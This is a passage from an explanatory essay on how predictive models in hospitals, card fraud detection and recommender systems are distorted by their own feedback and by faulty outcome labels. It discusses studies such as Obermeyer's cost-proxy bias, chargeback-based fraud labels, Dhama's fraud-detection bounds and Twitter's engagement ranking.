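When a model seems to be failing, a hospital will be tempted to retrain it or switch it off, and either can kill patients if the model looks worse because doctors are preventing the deaths it predicts. In the first example, 60 of every 100 alerts would have looked like false alarms before doctors began to act on them, and 90 do afterwards. If a manager switches the model off because of this increase, 30 more patients die each year.

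Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, reproduced the illusion of poor performance with a published hospital model. They kept the model unchanged and edited the records, adding treatments for patients it had flagged and changing some bad outcomes to good ones. The AUC fell further as the treatments became more frequent and more effective. Balcarcel and colleagues conclude that when clinicians follow a model's advice closely, apparently poor performance may be a reason to use the model more widely.

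A vendor could use the same argument to excuse any failing model, and some models' performance does decline. ACP Internist reports that the first wave of COVID-19 changed the pattern of sepsis alerts at several hospitals, and that one hospital temporarily switched its alerts off. Those models were performing poorly on a new kind of patient.

Patients who never triggered an alert offer a way to tell the two apart. Ansari and colleagues show that these patients' outcomes remain a fair test of the model as long as it affects care only through its alerts. If more of them start dying, the model's success can't be the reason, though they may be sicker than earlier patients. The test fails if staff are reassured by the absence of an alert and check on these patients less often, as Vaid and colleagues assumed in their simulation.

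Another approach is to add the averted outcomes back in. If 10 of 100 flagged patients die, and separate evidence shows that the extra treatment saved 30, then 40 would have died without it and the model is as accurate as before. Ansari and colleagues derived such corrections for the standard accuracy measures, and in their simulations the corrected figures stayed close to the true ones. The weak point is the estimate of 30, which has to come from comparing treated and untreated patients. If doctors chose whom to treat for reasons missing from the record, the estimate will be wrong, and the error can't be detected from the data.

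### Withholding predictions from some patients

Hiding the model's output for a random sample of patients would avoid that guesswork, because clinicians can't act on a prediction they don't see. Ansari and colleagues call this a perpetual or recurring randomised trial and object to it on ethical grounds. Once clinicians rely on a model and it becomes part of standard care, patients without its output may be at greater risk or get less than their fair share of attention.

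In the first example, if the hospital hides the alerts for 10 of the 100 patients with the dangerous pattern, about four of those 10 will die instead of one. The three extra deaths a year are far fewer than the 30 that follow if retraining silences the alerts, but causing them is still a terrible way to learn something the hospital already knew.

The objection is much weaker before anyone has shown that the model helps, because withholding an alert then doesn't deprive anyone of a known benefit. Balcarcel and colleagues note that few prognostic models have improved outcomes in intensive care, despite extensive research. An unproven alert might save a patient, or it might lead to unnecessary treatment and take a nurse away from someone sicker. Van Amsterdam and colleagues favour trials in which randomly chosen caregivers have access to the model and others don't. Such trials are expensive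 and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date.

If doctors always see the most alarming predictions and only the less urgent ones are hidden, retraining loses much of the evidence it needs, because the patients with the most alarming predictions are also those whose outcomes the model changes most. This policy might seem kinder, since doctors would still examine every patient and nobody in obvious danger would go without a warning.

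A better compromise is to randomise early, while the benefit is uncertain, and reuse the result. Ansari and colleagues argue that a treatment's effect often stays the same over time, so a hospital may need to estimate it only once. It could then use the estimate to correct later records and run a new trial only if the treatment or the patients change substantially. Permanently withholding warnings is easier to defend when a missed warning means a longer hospital stay than when it means a preventable death.

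### Spending as a proxy for need

In all these examples, the records correctly show whether a patient lived or died. Developers sometimes train a model on a less direct measure of what they care about. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. The software ranked patients by the likely cost of their care, on the reasoning that sicker people cost more.

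Sicker patients do cost more, but the health system also spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, partly because Black patients had poorer access to care. At the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that closing this gap would raise the share of Black patients among those selected for help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

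The cost records were accurate, and the software predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so a test on held-out costs would not have revealed the problem. The researchers found it by comparing the scores with a separate measure of health based on diagnoses and test results. When they worked with the manufacturer to predict a combination of cost and health instead, the bias fell by 84%.

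The study is rare in documenting the full sequence, in which the label misrepresented patients' needs, the developers trained on it, and a system in real use passed over sicker people as a result. The harm came from a choice of label that was wrong from the start, and the study doesn't show a model getting worse through repeated updates.

### Diseases recorded only after a test

A disease usually enters the record only if a doctor looks for it. Suppose two groups of 1,000 patients have the same rate of diabetes, 10%, but doctors test 80% of the first group and 40% of the second. If the doctors choose whom to test without regard to symptoms, the records will contain 80 cases from the first group and 40 from the second. A model trained on these records will predict half as much risk for the second group as for the first.

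This is a selective labels problem, but the missing labels may not be visible. A bank knows which repayment records are missing, whereas in a hospital database a patient who was never tested can look the same as one with a normal result, because neither has a diagnosis. The untested patients then enter the training data as healthy. If the hospital uses the model to decide whom to test, the second group will get fewer tests and its recorded rate will fall further, much as recorded crime in the urn model depended on where police patrolled.

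Dropping the untested patients from the data would solve the problem in this example, because doctors chose whom to test without looking at symptoms. In practice, doctors mostly test people who seem ill, so a model trained only on tested patients would overestimate the risk for everyone else. The hospital could instead test a small random sample of all its patients, or train the model on an outcome that gets recorded whether or not anyone ordered a test, such as an emergency admission for very high blood sugar. But emergency admissions include only the severe cases and may happen years later.

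### Diagnoses that raise payment

Payment rules, by contrast, can add diagnoses to the record. Medicare, the American public health insurance programme mainly for people over 65, pays private insurers a fixed amount for each person in a Medicare Advantage plan, and the amount is higher for people with more recorded illnesses. *Decoding Medicare Advantage Coding Intensity* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, gives the example of a 73-year-old man with diabetes and heart failure, for whom a plan receives $10,943 a year. If the insurer reviews his medical records and finds that he also meets the definition of morbid obesity, the payment rises to $12,911.

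MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, gives the latest official estimate in its annual report, *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026). It projects that risk scores in these plans will be about 10% higher in 2026 than those of similar people in traditional Medicare, where the government pays doctors and hospitals directly. The government deducts 5.9% to compensate, but the scores remain about 4% too high, which costs $22 billion. (KFF attributes a figure of $28 billion to MedPAC, but MedPAC's report gives $22 billion.) A larger cost, $57 billion, arises because people who choose private plans tend to need less care than their scores predict.

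A higher score may be accurate. MedPAC lists both fraud and more thorough documentation among the causes and says the two are often impossible to separate. Doctors in traditional Medicare have little reason to record every condition, so their records omit some real illnesses. Neither set of records reliably measures how sick people are.

The inflated codes didn't corrupt the government's payment model either, because the model doesn't learn from them. KFF explains that the agency that runs Medicare fits the model to diagnoses and spending in traditional Medicare, then applies it to the private plans' codes. The government overpays, but the incentive to inflate codes doesn't affect the training data. The agency has also changed the model to give less weight to conditions that private plans record unusually often, which helped reduce the excess from 10% in 2022 to 4%. From 2027 it will ignore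 diagnoses that insurers add from medical records without linking them to a visit.

An insurer that trains a clinical model on its own codes doesn't have this protection. Suppose it has 100 members with diagnosed heart failure, of whom 30 are hospitalized within a year. A review of old records then adds the diagnosis to 50 people with mild or doubtful symptoms, of whom three are hospitalized. The hospitalization rate among everyone with the diagnosis falls from 30% to 22%. A model that can't tell the two groups apart will learn that heart failure has become less dangerous and underestimate the risk for the original 100.

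AI now helps write the records too. "AI scribes" listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's notes, and related tools suggest billing codes. *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026), a report by GAO, the research and auditing office of Congress, cites a survey in which the share of clinicians using AI for notes or coding rose from 21% in 2024 to 28% in 2026. GAO found few independent studies of the tools' accuracy. Some tools don't keep the recording or transcript, so nobody can later compare the note with what the patient said.

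Clinicians who use these tools seem to record more diagnoses. DHInsights, a digital health website, reports that clinicians at Riverside Health in Virginia recorded 14% more payment-relevant diagnoses per visit with an AI scribe, and that diagnoses per visit at Texas Oncology rose from 3.0 to 4.1. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, found that doctors who adopted scribes billed for more work each week, partly because they saw 2.8% more patients. Insurers rejected these doctors' claims no more often than other doctors' claims. That suggests the paperwork met the insurers' rules, but it is weak evidence that every added diagnosis was right.

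Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing* examined six large health systems that had announced they were using AI scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of visits billed at the higher levels of complexity rose by 12 to 20 percentage points for new patients and by 7 to 12 points for established ones. Trilliant Health thinks the most likely explanation is that doctors used to bill for less work than they did. The data can't show whether this is right, because the study has no comparison group, the billing rules changed in 2021, and most scribes came into use only near the end of the period. Higher-level billing also rose in doctors' offices generally, where the share of visits with one common higher-level code went from 38.5% to 45.0% between 2018 and 2023.

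Even a perfectly accurate scribe would make a model trained on older notes less accurate. If doctors used to mention depression only when it was severe, and the scribe records every mild case, the same word now describes a healthier group of patients. The old model will overestimate their risk until someone retrains it. Billing levels are also changing because the insurer Cigna began in October 2025 to automatically lower many claims by one level unless the notes clearly supported the higher one. A model that uses the paid level to measure how complex a patient's illness was would partly learn Cigna's payment policy.

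## What do fraud detectors learn from late, missing and false fraud reports?

Banks seldom find out for themselves whether a card payment they approved was fraudulent. They mostly rely on customers to notice and report fraud, which can take weeks, and some customers report purchases they made themselves as fraud. Fraud models train on these reports, so training on faulty outcome reports is better documented in fraud detection than in warfare. Researchers still largely haven't measured how much worse the faulty reports make the models.

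### From a card payment to a training label

When someone pays by card, a model scores the payment for fraud risk, and the bank approves it, declines it or asks for more proof of identity. If the bank declines it, nobody learns whether it was fraudulent. If the bank approves it, the cardholder may later see a charge they don't recognise and request a chargeback, which reverses the payment. That request eventually reaches the training data as the label "fraud".

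Suppose criminals attempt 100 frauds. The bank declines 40 and approves 60. Victims report 48 of the 60, but only half of those reports arrive before the next training run. In the same period, 16 cardholders falsely claim that their own purchases were fraudulent.

| What happened | Number | Label at training time |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud that the bank declined | 40 | None |
| Fraud that nobody reports | 12 | "Genuine" |
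| Fraud that the victim reports too late | 24 | "Genuine" for now |
| Fraud that the victim reports in time | 24 | "Fraud" |
| Genuine purchase with a false claim | 16 | "Fraud" |

The training data contains 40 fraud labels, of which 16 are wrong, so 76 of the 100 real frauds have no fraud label. Once the late reports come in, there would be 64 fraud labels, but 52 real frauds would still have none.

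The numbers in this example are invented, but real systems follow these steps. *A Survey of Online Card Payment Fraud Detection using Data Mining-based Methods* (2020) reports that a payment is usually labelled as fraud because of a chargeback, but that cardholders overlook some frauds and request some chargebacks for other reasons. *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2017), by Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, describes a system modelled on one in daily use at a partner company. If nobody disputes a payment within a set period, such as a month, it enters the training set as genuine.

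False claims can teach the model to flag purchases made on the cardholder's own phone and shipped to the cardholder's own address. Overlooked frauds are often small, so small charges can look safer than they are. Late reports can make the newest fraud methods look safe. As with rejected loan applications, the model learns nothing from declined payments.

The total number of fraud labels may not reveal these errors. If there were 36 false claims instead of 16, the data would contain 60 fraud labels, the same as the number of frauds the bank approved, but more than half of the labels would be wrong.

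Missing outcomes also make it hard to judge a fraud check after a trial. *Doing good by fighting fraud* (2021) tested Daredevil, which asks customers to verify their card when a payment looks suspicious. Over three months in one app, Daredevil checked 12,474 payments, passing 7,612 and blocking 4,862. Only 12 of the passed payments led to chargebacks, and the paper reports this 0.16% as the false negative rate. But a false negative rate is normally the share of frauds that get through, which depends on how many of the blocked payments were fraudulent. The rate would be 0.25% (12 of 4,874) if all of them were, and 50% if only 12 were. The paper also acknowledges that some victims may not have reported a fraud.

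### How late the reports arrive

Published delays range from a day to half a year, partly because researchers measure the time to different events. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) found that a real system blocked 1% of defrauded cards within an hour of the first fraud, 30% within a day, and a large majority within a week to ten days. In the 2020 survey, a typical chargeback request comes nearly a month after the payment. *Proactive Detection of Model Degradation in Financial Fraud Prediction with Delayed Labels* (2025) reports that the labels confirming fraud take one to six months to arrive.

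Most academic studies assume a reporting delay of a week to ten days. That seems reasonable for a model that learns from blocked cards, but too short for one that learns from chargebacks. Even careful measurements can miss the slowest reports. *TRIDENT-Seq* (2026) measured reporting delays for payments made in April and May 2026, using the labels that had arrived by late October. It therefore missed reports that took longer than about five to seven months, which makes the delays look shorter than they are.

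A missing report is still some evidence that a payment was legitimate, and *Delay Complexity Dimension* (2026) argues more generally that delayed labels carry information. Suppose the bank in the example approved 6,000 payments, including the 60 frauds, so 1% were fraudulent. At training time, 24 victims have reported fraud, and 0.6% of the payments without a report are fraudulent. Once all the reports have arrived, that share falls to 0.2%.

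An engineer could therefore train on recent payments and label the undisputed ones as 0.6% likely to be fraudulent, instead of calling them all genuine. The 0.6% is a guess based on an assumed reporting rate, and it will be too low if criminals switch to small charges that few victims notice. The engineer could instead wait for the reports, but the detector would then learn from older frauds.

### What investigators learn by telephone

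Bank investigators phone some cardholders whose payments look suspicious, and can label those payments the same day. Building on their earlier paper, Dal Pozzolo and colleagues made this feedback a separate part of the learning problem. Most previous research had assumed that every payment's label arrived promptly, for instance at the end of each day.

In their model, investigators check a fixed number of the riskiest payments each day and label all the recent payments on those cards. The labels for all other payments arrive together some days later. The researchers trained one classifier on the investigators' labels and another on the delayed labels, then combined the two predictions. They tested this method on more than 75 million online payments from three years and report that it was particularly effective.

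The two are kept apart partly because investigators' labels would be heavily outnumbered. Seventy-five million payments in three years is about 68,000 a day. If investigators labelled 500 of those, they would supply less than 1% of the examples for a single classifier trained on everything. It would learn mostly from payments that were weeks old, and the most recent evidence would have little effect.

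The investigators' labels are also selective, because the current model's scores determine which cards they check. A new kind of fraud that scores low won't prompt a call, so the bank still depends on victims to report it.

### Cardholders who dispute their own purchases

In first-party misuse, a cardholder falsely reports their own purchase as fraud. Redo's *Chargeback statistics for 2026, with a named source for every number* quotes the best available estimate, from Visa, that this accounts for roughly 20% of fraud disputes, and 30% for online merchants with many sales. In the worked example, false claims make up 40% of the fraud labels, twice Visa's general figure. The example's 24 true reports would come with 6 false ones at a 20% share, and about 10 at 30%.

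Most figures on this subject come from companies with a commercial interest in it. Redo provides services to online merchants, and Visa offers merchants tools for handling disputes. The estimate may still be right, but nobody seems to have checked it against an independent sample of disputes.

Merchants' success in fighting chargebacks isn't a good substitute. Redo cites Chargebacks911, another company in the business, as finding that merchants win about 44.6% of the disputes they fight. They presumably fight the ones they expect to win, and they can lose against a dishonest customer because they didn't keep proof of delivery. Across all chargebacks, they recover only 10.7%. Most claims therefore stand, true or false, and a bank that takes its labels from the final result will record them as fraud.

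Gaurav Dhama, a researcher at Mastercard, published three theoretical papers on payment labels in May 2026. One of them, *Fraud Type Decomposition and the Observation-Mechanism Taxonomy* (Dhama, 2026), assumes that cardholders decide whether to make a false claim by weighing the likely refund against the hassle and the risk of a penalty. For a $200 purchase with an 85% chance of a refund and $5 worth of hassle, a false claim is worth $165 before any penalty. If the penalty is $2,000, the cardholder can expect to lose $135 when the bank catches 15% of false claims, but to gain $125 when it catches only 2%. Allowing for some errors in cardholders' calculations, the model predicts that they falsely dispute 6.3% of genuine purchases in the first case and 92.4% in the second.

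Dhama argues that a payment network could tip from the first state into the second, because false claims contaminate the data from which the bank learns to spot false claims. This is possible, but the paper doesn't derive it from the bank's incentives. By the paper's cost calculation, a bank has more reason to challenge disputes when more of them are false, which would push the rate of false disputes back down. The paper's percentages are also unrealistically high. Redo reports that since April 2026 Visa has treated a merchant as excessive at 1.5%, so even the "low" figure of 6.3% is about four times that level. Even so, a bank that makes disputes easier may get more false labels as well as more true ones.

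### Frauds that no victim reports

Dhama sorts fraud into five classes, including stolen cards and false claims, according to who produces the label. The other three classes rarely lead to a useful report while the fraud is going on.

In one type of fraud, a gang invents a customer by combining a real identity number with a made-up name, and opens a card account with a $2,000 limit. For six months it makes small purchases and pays every bill, so the bank raises the limit to $15,000. Then the gang spends the whole amount in three days and disappears. The bank writes off the debt about four months later. Every "genuine" label before the final spree was correct, even though the account was fraudulent from the start.

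Another class involves dishonest merchants, such as an illegal casino that processes its customers' deposits as sales of electronics. The gamblers know what they paid for and don't complain, so detection depends on the bank that handles the merchant's payments. Dhama assumes that such banks would label about 4% of these transactions in time.

The last class consists of scams in which victims send the money themselves. The customer makes the payment on their own phone, and the bank may refuse to class it as fraud. Dhama proves that no model can do better than chance if scam payments have exactly the same recorded features as ordinary ones. In practice they usually differ in some way, such as going to a new recipient. The detection rates in the paper's tables are illustrations based on assumed numbers, and Dhama lists the lack of empirical validation as a limitation.

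### A limit on detection

Dhama (2026), in *The Fundamental Limits of Fraud Detection in Card Payment Networks*, asks how well even the best learner could do with such labels. The answer is a lower limit on regret, which is the extra loss a system suffers compared with the best decision rule it could have picked in hindsight. The limit applies to the hardest situation an opponent could create:

regret ≥ c · √[ (KT + D) · log N / ((1 − u)(1 − d)s²) ]

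Here T is the number of payments and K is the number of possible actions, which is three (approve, challenge or decline). D is the total delay of all the labels, N measures how many decision rules the system chooses from, and c is a constant. Banks never report a share u of the labels and decline a share d of payments. The slope from the formula for reported success rates is s = 1 − f − m, which shrinks as more labels are wrong.

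The effects of missing reports, declined payments and wrong labels multiply. If banks never report 20% of labels, decline 15% of payments and have error rates that add up to 10%, the limit is about 35% higher than with perfect labels. Delay instead adds to the numerator of the formula for the limit, although the paper's abstract puts all four faults in the denominator.

Delay may matter most of all in a busy network, because Dhama counts it in payments rather than days. At a million payments a month, a label that takes a month to arrive is a million payments late. D is then more than 3,000 times KT, even if only one payment in a hundred ever gets a label. Halving the delay would lower the limit by 29%, while getting banks to report the missing 20% of labels would lower it by 11%.

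Dhama concludes that better reporting can do more for fraud detection than more complex models. That may well be true, but the theorem doesn't establish it. Regret measures how far a system falls short of the best rule available to it. A more complex model may make a much better rule available, and regret doesn't count that gain. A larger N even raises the limit in the formula. The proof also outlines how known results combine but doesn't derive the bound in full. Dhama also says that real systems may be far from the limit.

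### Why criminals gain where labels are slow

The limit gets worse when delays are uneven. Suppose labels arrive in time for 90% of payments in one half and 10% in the other. The limit is then about two thirds higher than if every payment had a 50% chance of a timely label, even though the average is the same. Criminals can make the detector's task harder still by concentrating on the half where labels usually arrive late.

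For example, a gang might find a trick that the model doesn't detect and use it 20 times a day. If fraud labels take ten days to arrive, the gang can make 200 payments before the model can learn from the first one, and if they take ninety days, it can make 1,800. Until the labels arrive, the training data record these payments as genuine, so each retraining may lower the fraud score the model gives them.

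The gang only needs to know where disputes take a long time to resolve, not how the model works. Dhama's suggested targets are cross-border payments, types of shop with many unclear chargebacks, and banks that report badly. Dhama says fraud specialists already believe that criminals target these areas, and the theorem shows that doing so would benefit them, but the paper has no data on where criminals actually attack.

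Banks have some defences that the theorem leaves out. Investigators may phone a victim long before a formal dispute ends, and the card's next payments can reveal the fraud. In the 2022 study of blocked cards, more than 90% of the accounts had at least one more transaction within a day of the first fraud, when the system had blocked only 30% of the cards.

### Estimating the missing labels

*Causal Label Recovery in Payment Networks* (Dhama, 2026) proposes a way to reconstruct what the labels would have been. In its worked example, a fraudulent payment has a 60% chance of being approved, an approved fraud has an 80% chance of being reported by the victim, and a report has a 50% chance of arriving in time. Only 24% of frauds therefore produce a label in time, so each true fraud label stands for about 4.2 frauds.

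Applying the same weight to all 40 labels would count the false claims too and give an estimate of 167 frauds. Dhama therefore corrects each label for the expected error rate before weighting it. This requires knowing the error rate, which the paper suggests estimating from independent investigations or from disputes that merchants have contested.

The method also uses a model's predictions, in case the weights are wrong. For example, a bank approves 600 of 1,000 similar payments, and a model predicts that 8% are fraudulent, which is 80 of the 1,000 and 48 of the 600. But 60 of the approved payments are fraudulent, 12 more than predicted. Dividing 12 by the 60% approval rate gives 20, and adding this to the 80 gives an estimate of 100 frauds. If the model had correctly predicted 10%, there would have been no difference to correct for, so a mistake about the approval rate would not have affected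 the estimate.

Dhama applies this idea separately to approval, reporting and delay, and calls the result a sequential triply robust estimator. At each step, either the probability or the prediction has to be right. The bank also has to approve some payments of every kind. If it blocks all payments to a type of shop, there are no approved payments to scale up, and the estimate for those shops is pure extrapolation.

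The method assumes that the bank's decision to approve a payment depends only on information in the data. If the bank declined a payment because of a private warning about the account, this assumption fails and the method will underestimate fraud among declined payments.

The assumption about reporting can't be right as written. It requires that, among approved payments with the same features, a fraud report is just as likely for a genuine payment as for a fraudulent one. But people mostly file fraud reports because a payment was fraudulent. If only victims filed them, every report would concern a fraud, and the formula would give a fraud rate of 100%. The paper's examples use reporting rates such as 70%, which make sense only as the share of frauds that victims report.

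*Fraud Detection via Bayesian Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Gaussian Processes and Multilayer Networks* (2026) has a more workable version, which assumes that every real fraud has the same chance of going unrecorded and that no legitimate case is ever recorded as fraud. The first assumption is doubtful for cards, since victims overlook small charges more often than large ones. First-party misuse violates the second, because cardholders falsely report their own purchases as fraud. Dhama similarly restricts the recovery method to fraud by outsiders, because dishonest cardholders choose whether to file a report and so have no fixed reporting rate.

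The same paper calculates how long to wait before training. For a typical card network, where half of the chargebacks arrive within 23 days, it recommends using corrected labels on payments up to two weeks old and puts the optimal wait close to zero days. Uncorrected labels would need a wait of 77 to 120 days. The near-zero optimum comes from an approximation for slowly changing fraud, which Dhama uses outside its valid range. At zero days no labels have arrived, and the paper's formula gives an infinite error. Solving the equation exactly, with the same assumed figures, gives about 31 days. That is less than half of 77 days, so corrected labels would still shorten the wait if the assumptions hold.

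None of the three papers tests its results on real or simulated payments. A simulation would show how well Dhama's recovery method works when its assumptions fail, because it keeps the true outcomes, as Baumann's did. Dhama argues that the method cannot be validated directly because nobody has the true labels, which is a fair point about real payments.

### Watching a model before the labels arrive

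When labels arrive late, a bank also can't tell whether its current model still works. *Proactive Detection of Model Degradation* calls this wait a "blind period" and proposes PRODEM, a system that uses a second model to predict when the fraud model is getting worse, based on signs visible without labels. According to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), PRODEM works month by month. That is useful when labels take half a year, but a fraud gang can cause heavy losses within a month.

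A widely used alternative, from the software company NannyML, estimates accuracy from the fraud model's confidence. If the model flags 100 payments and gives each an 80% chance of fraud, the method estimates that 80 are fraudulent. This works as long as the probabilities are right. If customers' habits change and only 50 of the flagged payments are fraudulent, the estimate will stay at 80 until somebody corrects the model.

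Like a test on held-out reports, neither approach can reveal that a model has learned to predict complaints instead of fraud.

### A good detector with a precision of 17%

Incomplete labels can make a detector look useless even if it never trained on them. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (He and Loh, 2026) describes an attack in the first half of 2025 on Grab, a Southeast Asian ride-hailing and payments company. Criminals linked stolen credit cards to fake accounts, topped up the balances and spent the money with merchants who were part of the scheme.

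He and Loh's detector looks for merchants with an implausibly high share of customers whose phones show signs of tampering. One such customer proves little, but a merchant where nearly all the customers' phones show these signs is very suspicious. In quiet periods, the detector gave no merchant a score above about 30, but during the attack scores reached about 254.

The researchers replayed the attack and compared the accounts that the detector flagged with a police list of confirmed fraudsters. Only 81 of the 466 flagged accounts were on the list, a precision of 17.38%. They then checked 20 of the other 385 by hand and found that Grab had deactivated all 20. With a sample that small, up to about 16% of the 385 could still be innocent. Even then, 404 of the 466 would be fraudulent, so He and Loh put the true precision at 87% or more.

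The check is imperfect because Grab used its own judgement to deactivate accounts, and may have relied on some of the same warning signs as the detector. But the police had confirmed only a few hundred accounts, so the list was bound to leave many out.

For comparison, the paper describes another attack, in which criminals abused discount codes. Flagging everyone who used a discount had a precision of about 16%, measured against accounts that staff had reviewed and blocked. The precision was low because most people who use discounts are honest. A manager who saw only the scores would probably have rejected both methods, because they look equally bad.

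## What do recommender systems learn from clicks, ratings and purchases?

Recommender systems choose which videos, posts or products to show each person. They get far more outcome feedback than a bank or hospital does, because every click, pause and purchase can become a label. They also strongly influence what people choose. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports that recommendations drive about 80% of viewing on Netflix.

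Suppose an online shop recommends a kettle. One customer clicks on it because the photo looks odd, then leaves. The click is recorded accurately but is a poor proxy for wanting a kettle. A better kettle that the shop never shows gets no clicks at all, a case of selective labels. The first kettle's five-star reviews may be false reports from people the seller paid. Another customer clicks today and buys on Saturday, but the shop retrains its model tonight and counts that click as one that led to no sale.

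### What Twitter users thought of their timelines

Social media platforms rank posts largely by predicted engagement, which includes clicks, likes, replies and viewing time. In April 2023 Twitter's ranking predicted ten kinds of engagement, including lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested how well this ranking matched what users said they wanted.

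In February 2023, researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users. A browser extension collected the top ten tweets from each person's engagement-ranked timeline and hid them until the survey. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Users then saw all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

Overall, users rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher than those in the chronological timeline, by 0.06 standard deviations. They rated its political tweets lower than the chronological timeline's political tweets, by 0.18 standard deviations. Given one random tweet from each timeline, a user would prefer the algorithm's about 52% of the time, but only about 45% if both were political (counting ties as half). The algorithm's political tweets were also much angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations.

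Twitter's own experiments had found that the engagement ranking kept people on the site longer. So engagement was a weak but usable proxy for satisfaction on average, but it pointed the wrong way for politics. Because the error depended on the option being ranked, a check of average satisfaction would have missed it.

The audit shows what a deployed system selected at one point in time, but not that repeated updates had made it worse. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. The chronological timeline was also not a neutral baseline, because years of recommendations had influenced whom people followed.

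### Do clicks reveal what people really want?

The usual defence of using engagement as feedback is that people's behaviour is better evidence of what they like than their statements are. Economists call preferences inferred from behaviour "revealed preferences". Watching a documentary takes an hour, while telling a researcher you like documentaries takes a second. People who dislike a feed can also leave, and Twitter's users could switch to the chronological timeline. The small overall advantage of Twitter's algorithm gives this argument some support.

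Critics reply that a click is often a reflex. People slow down to look at a car crash without wanting more car crashes, and a system that learns from how long people look can't distinguish attention from preference. A click is also a choice among the items on the screen, so it is weak evidence of what the person would have chosen from everything available. Engagement doesn't always match considered judgement either, since users rated the political tweets selected by the algorithm lower than the chronological ones.

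A defender of revealed preference could answer that the survey is at fault, because people may not like to admit that they enjoy angry tweets. The audit can't rule this out. Evidence alone can't settle the dispute, because someone has to decide whether the true outcome is what a person watches or what they are later glad to have watched. Revealed preference seems most convincing for deliberate acts, such as following an account, and least convincing for lingering on a post.

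Stated preferences also have drawbacks. Milli and colleagues built a third timeline for each user from the ten tweets the user rated highest out of about twenty. It was less angry and less partisan than the engagement timeline, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the user's political opponents. Tweets attacking those opponents were about as common in both timelines.

### Experiments that change the ranking

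A field experiment can go beyond an audit's comparison of lists of posts and measure how a different ranking affects people over time. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to alter the Facebook, X and Reddit feeds of American volunteers for six months around the 2024 election. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to the platforms' normal ranking or one of five alternatives, such as one that promoted constructive posts and demoted insulting ones.

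After the rankings changed, the time people spent fell by about 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, but rose by 19 seconds a day on X. X's original ranking was therefore apparently not the best available even for keeping people on the site, at least on desktop computers, the only devices the extension could reach.

On average, people with the altered feeds reported slightly worse experiences, by 0.038 standard deviations, which is awkward for critics of engagement-based ranking. Most of this difference came from two rankings that brought in posts from accounts people didn't follow. One added news, and the other added posts that contradicted political stereotypes. The ranking that only reordered posts, promoting constructive ones and demoting toxic ones, had no detectable negative effect on people's reported experiences.

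Other experiments keep the platform's system and add a better label, user satisfaction. *MTRec* (2025) started with a short-video recommender that learned only whether users clicked, and added an estimate of how satisfied they were afterwards. Average viewing time rose by about 7%. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) trained a recommender on users' answers to satisfaction questionnaires. In a seven-day test on 5.1% of a platform's traffic, both watch time and reported satisfaction rose.

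Clicks evidently left out useful information, which the platforms could add without losing engagement. But viewing time is itself a proxy, and a week is too short to find out whether people are glad they watched more. Questionnaire answers can also be biased. *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026) proposes a correction for this bias and reports gains over the questionnaire-trained system in another seven-day test. The gains were in return visits, watch time, likes and comments, which are only indirect evidence that users were more satisfied.

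### How an early lead grows

Suppose a website has two equally good videos, A and B, and people who see either video click on it 10% of the time. On Monday the site shows each to 500 people. By luck, A gets 54 clicks and B gets 46. From Tuesday on, the site puts the video with the most clicks at the top, where all 1,000 daily visitors see it. Only 200 of them scroll down to the other.

| | Video A | Video B |
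|---|---|---|
| Clicks on Monday | 54 | 46 |
| Views per day from Tuesday | 1,000 | 200 |
| Clicks per day from Tuesday | 100 | 20 |
| Total clicks by Sunday night | 654 | 166 |

After a week A has almost four times as many clicks, and all of them are real. B could not catch up even if it were much better, because with 200 views a day it would need half of the people who saw it to click just to match A's 100 daily clicks. This works much like the urn model, with screen space in place of police patrols.

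Dividing clicks by views would remove the error here, since both videos have a click rate of about 10%. But a video that nobody has seen has no click rate, and people may click on the top item just because it is at the top.

A field experiment on a short-video platform, reported in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026), suggests how much a recommender can miss in this way. The platform tried to reduce late-night use by boosting videos in which celebrities told viewers to go to sleep. The boost ran between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen group of users, whose late-night use rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%. The increase lasted for weeks after the boost ended.

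Luo and colleagues think the recommender had underestimated some users' interest in celebrities. It seldom showed these users celebrity videos, so it had little evidence that they would watch them. The campaign supplied that evidence, and afterwards the feed contained more related videos. Random assignment is convincing evidence that the campaign increased use, but the explanation is less certain, because the campaign may also have given people a new interest in celebrity videos, which would have changed their clicks and then their feeds.

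On either account, the recommender learned something true about its users but became worse at achieving the campaign's goal. Its label was engagement, so better data helped it keep people awake. If a platform fixes its exposure problem but keeps a poor proxy, it may optimize for that proxy more effectively.

Better algorithms can reduce the advantage of popular items. Aridor and colleagues explain that a recommender with too little data on a lesser-known title tends to recommend the hits instead. They analysed an experiment on 8,559,252 Netflix subscribers from February to April 2025, in which one group kept the old recommender for 60 days while the other received every improvement Netflix made. The improvements raised total viewing and shifted it from the biggest hits to moderately popular titles. The most obscure titles hardly benefited, probably because they still had too few viewers for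 the recommender to learn from. All six researchers worked for Netflix, but the experiment was large and randomised, so the result is hard to dismiss.

### Do feedback loops narrow what people see?

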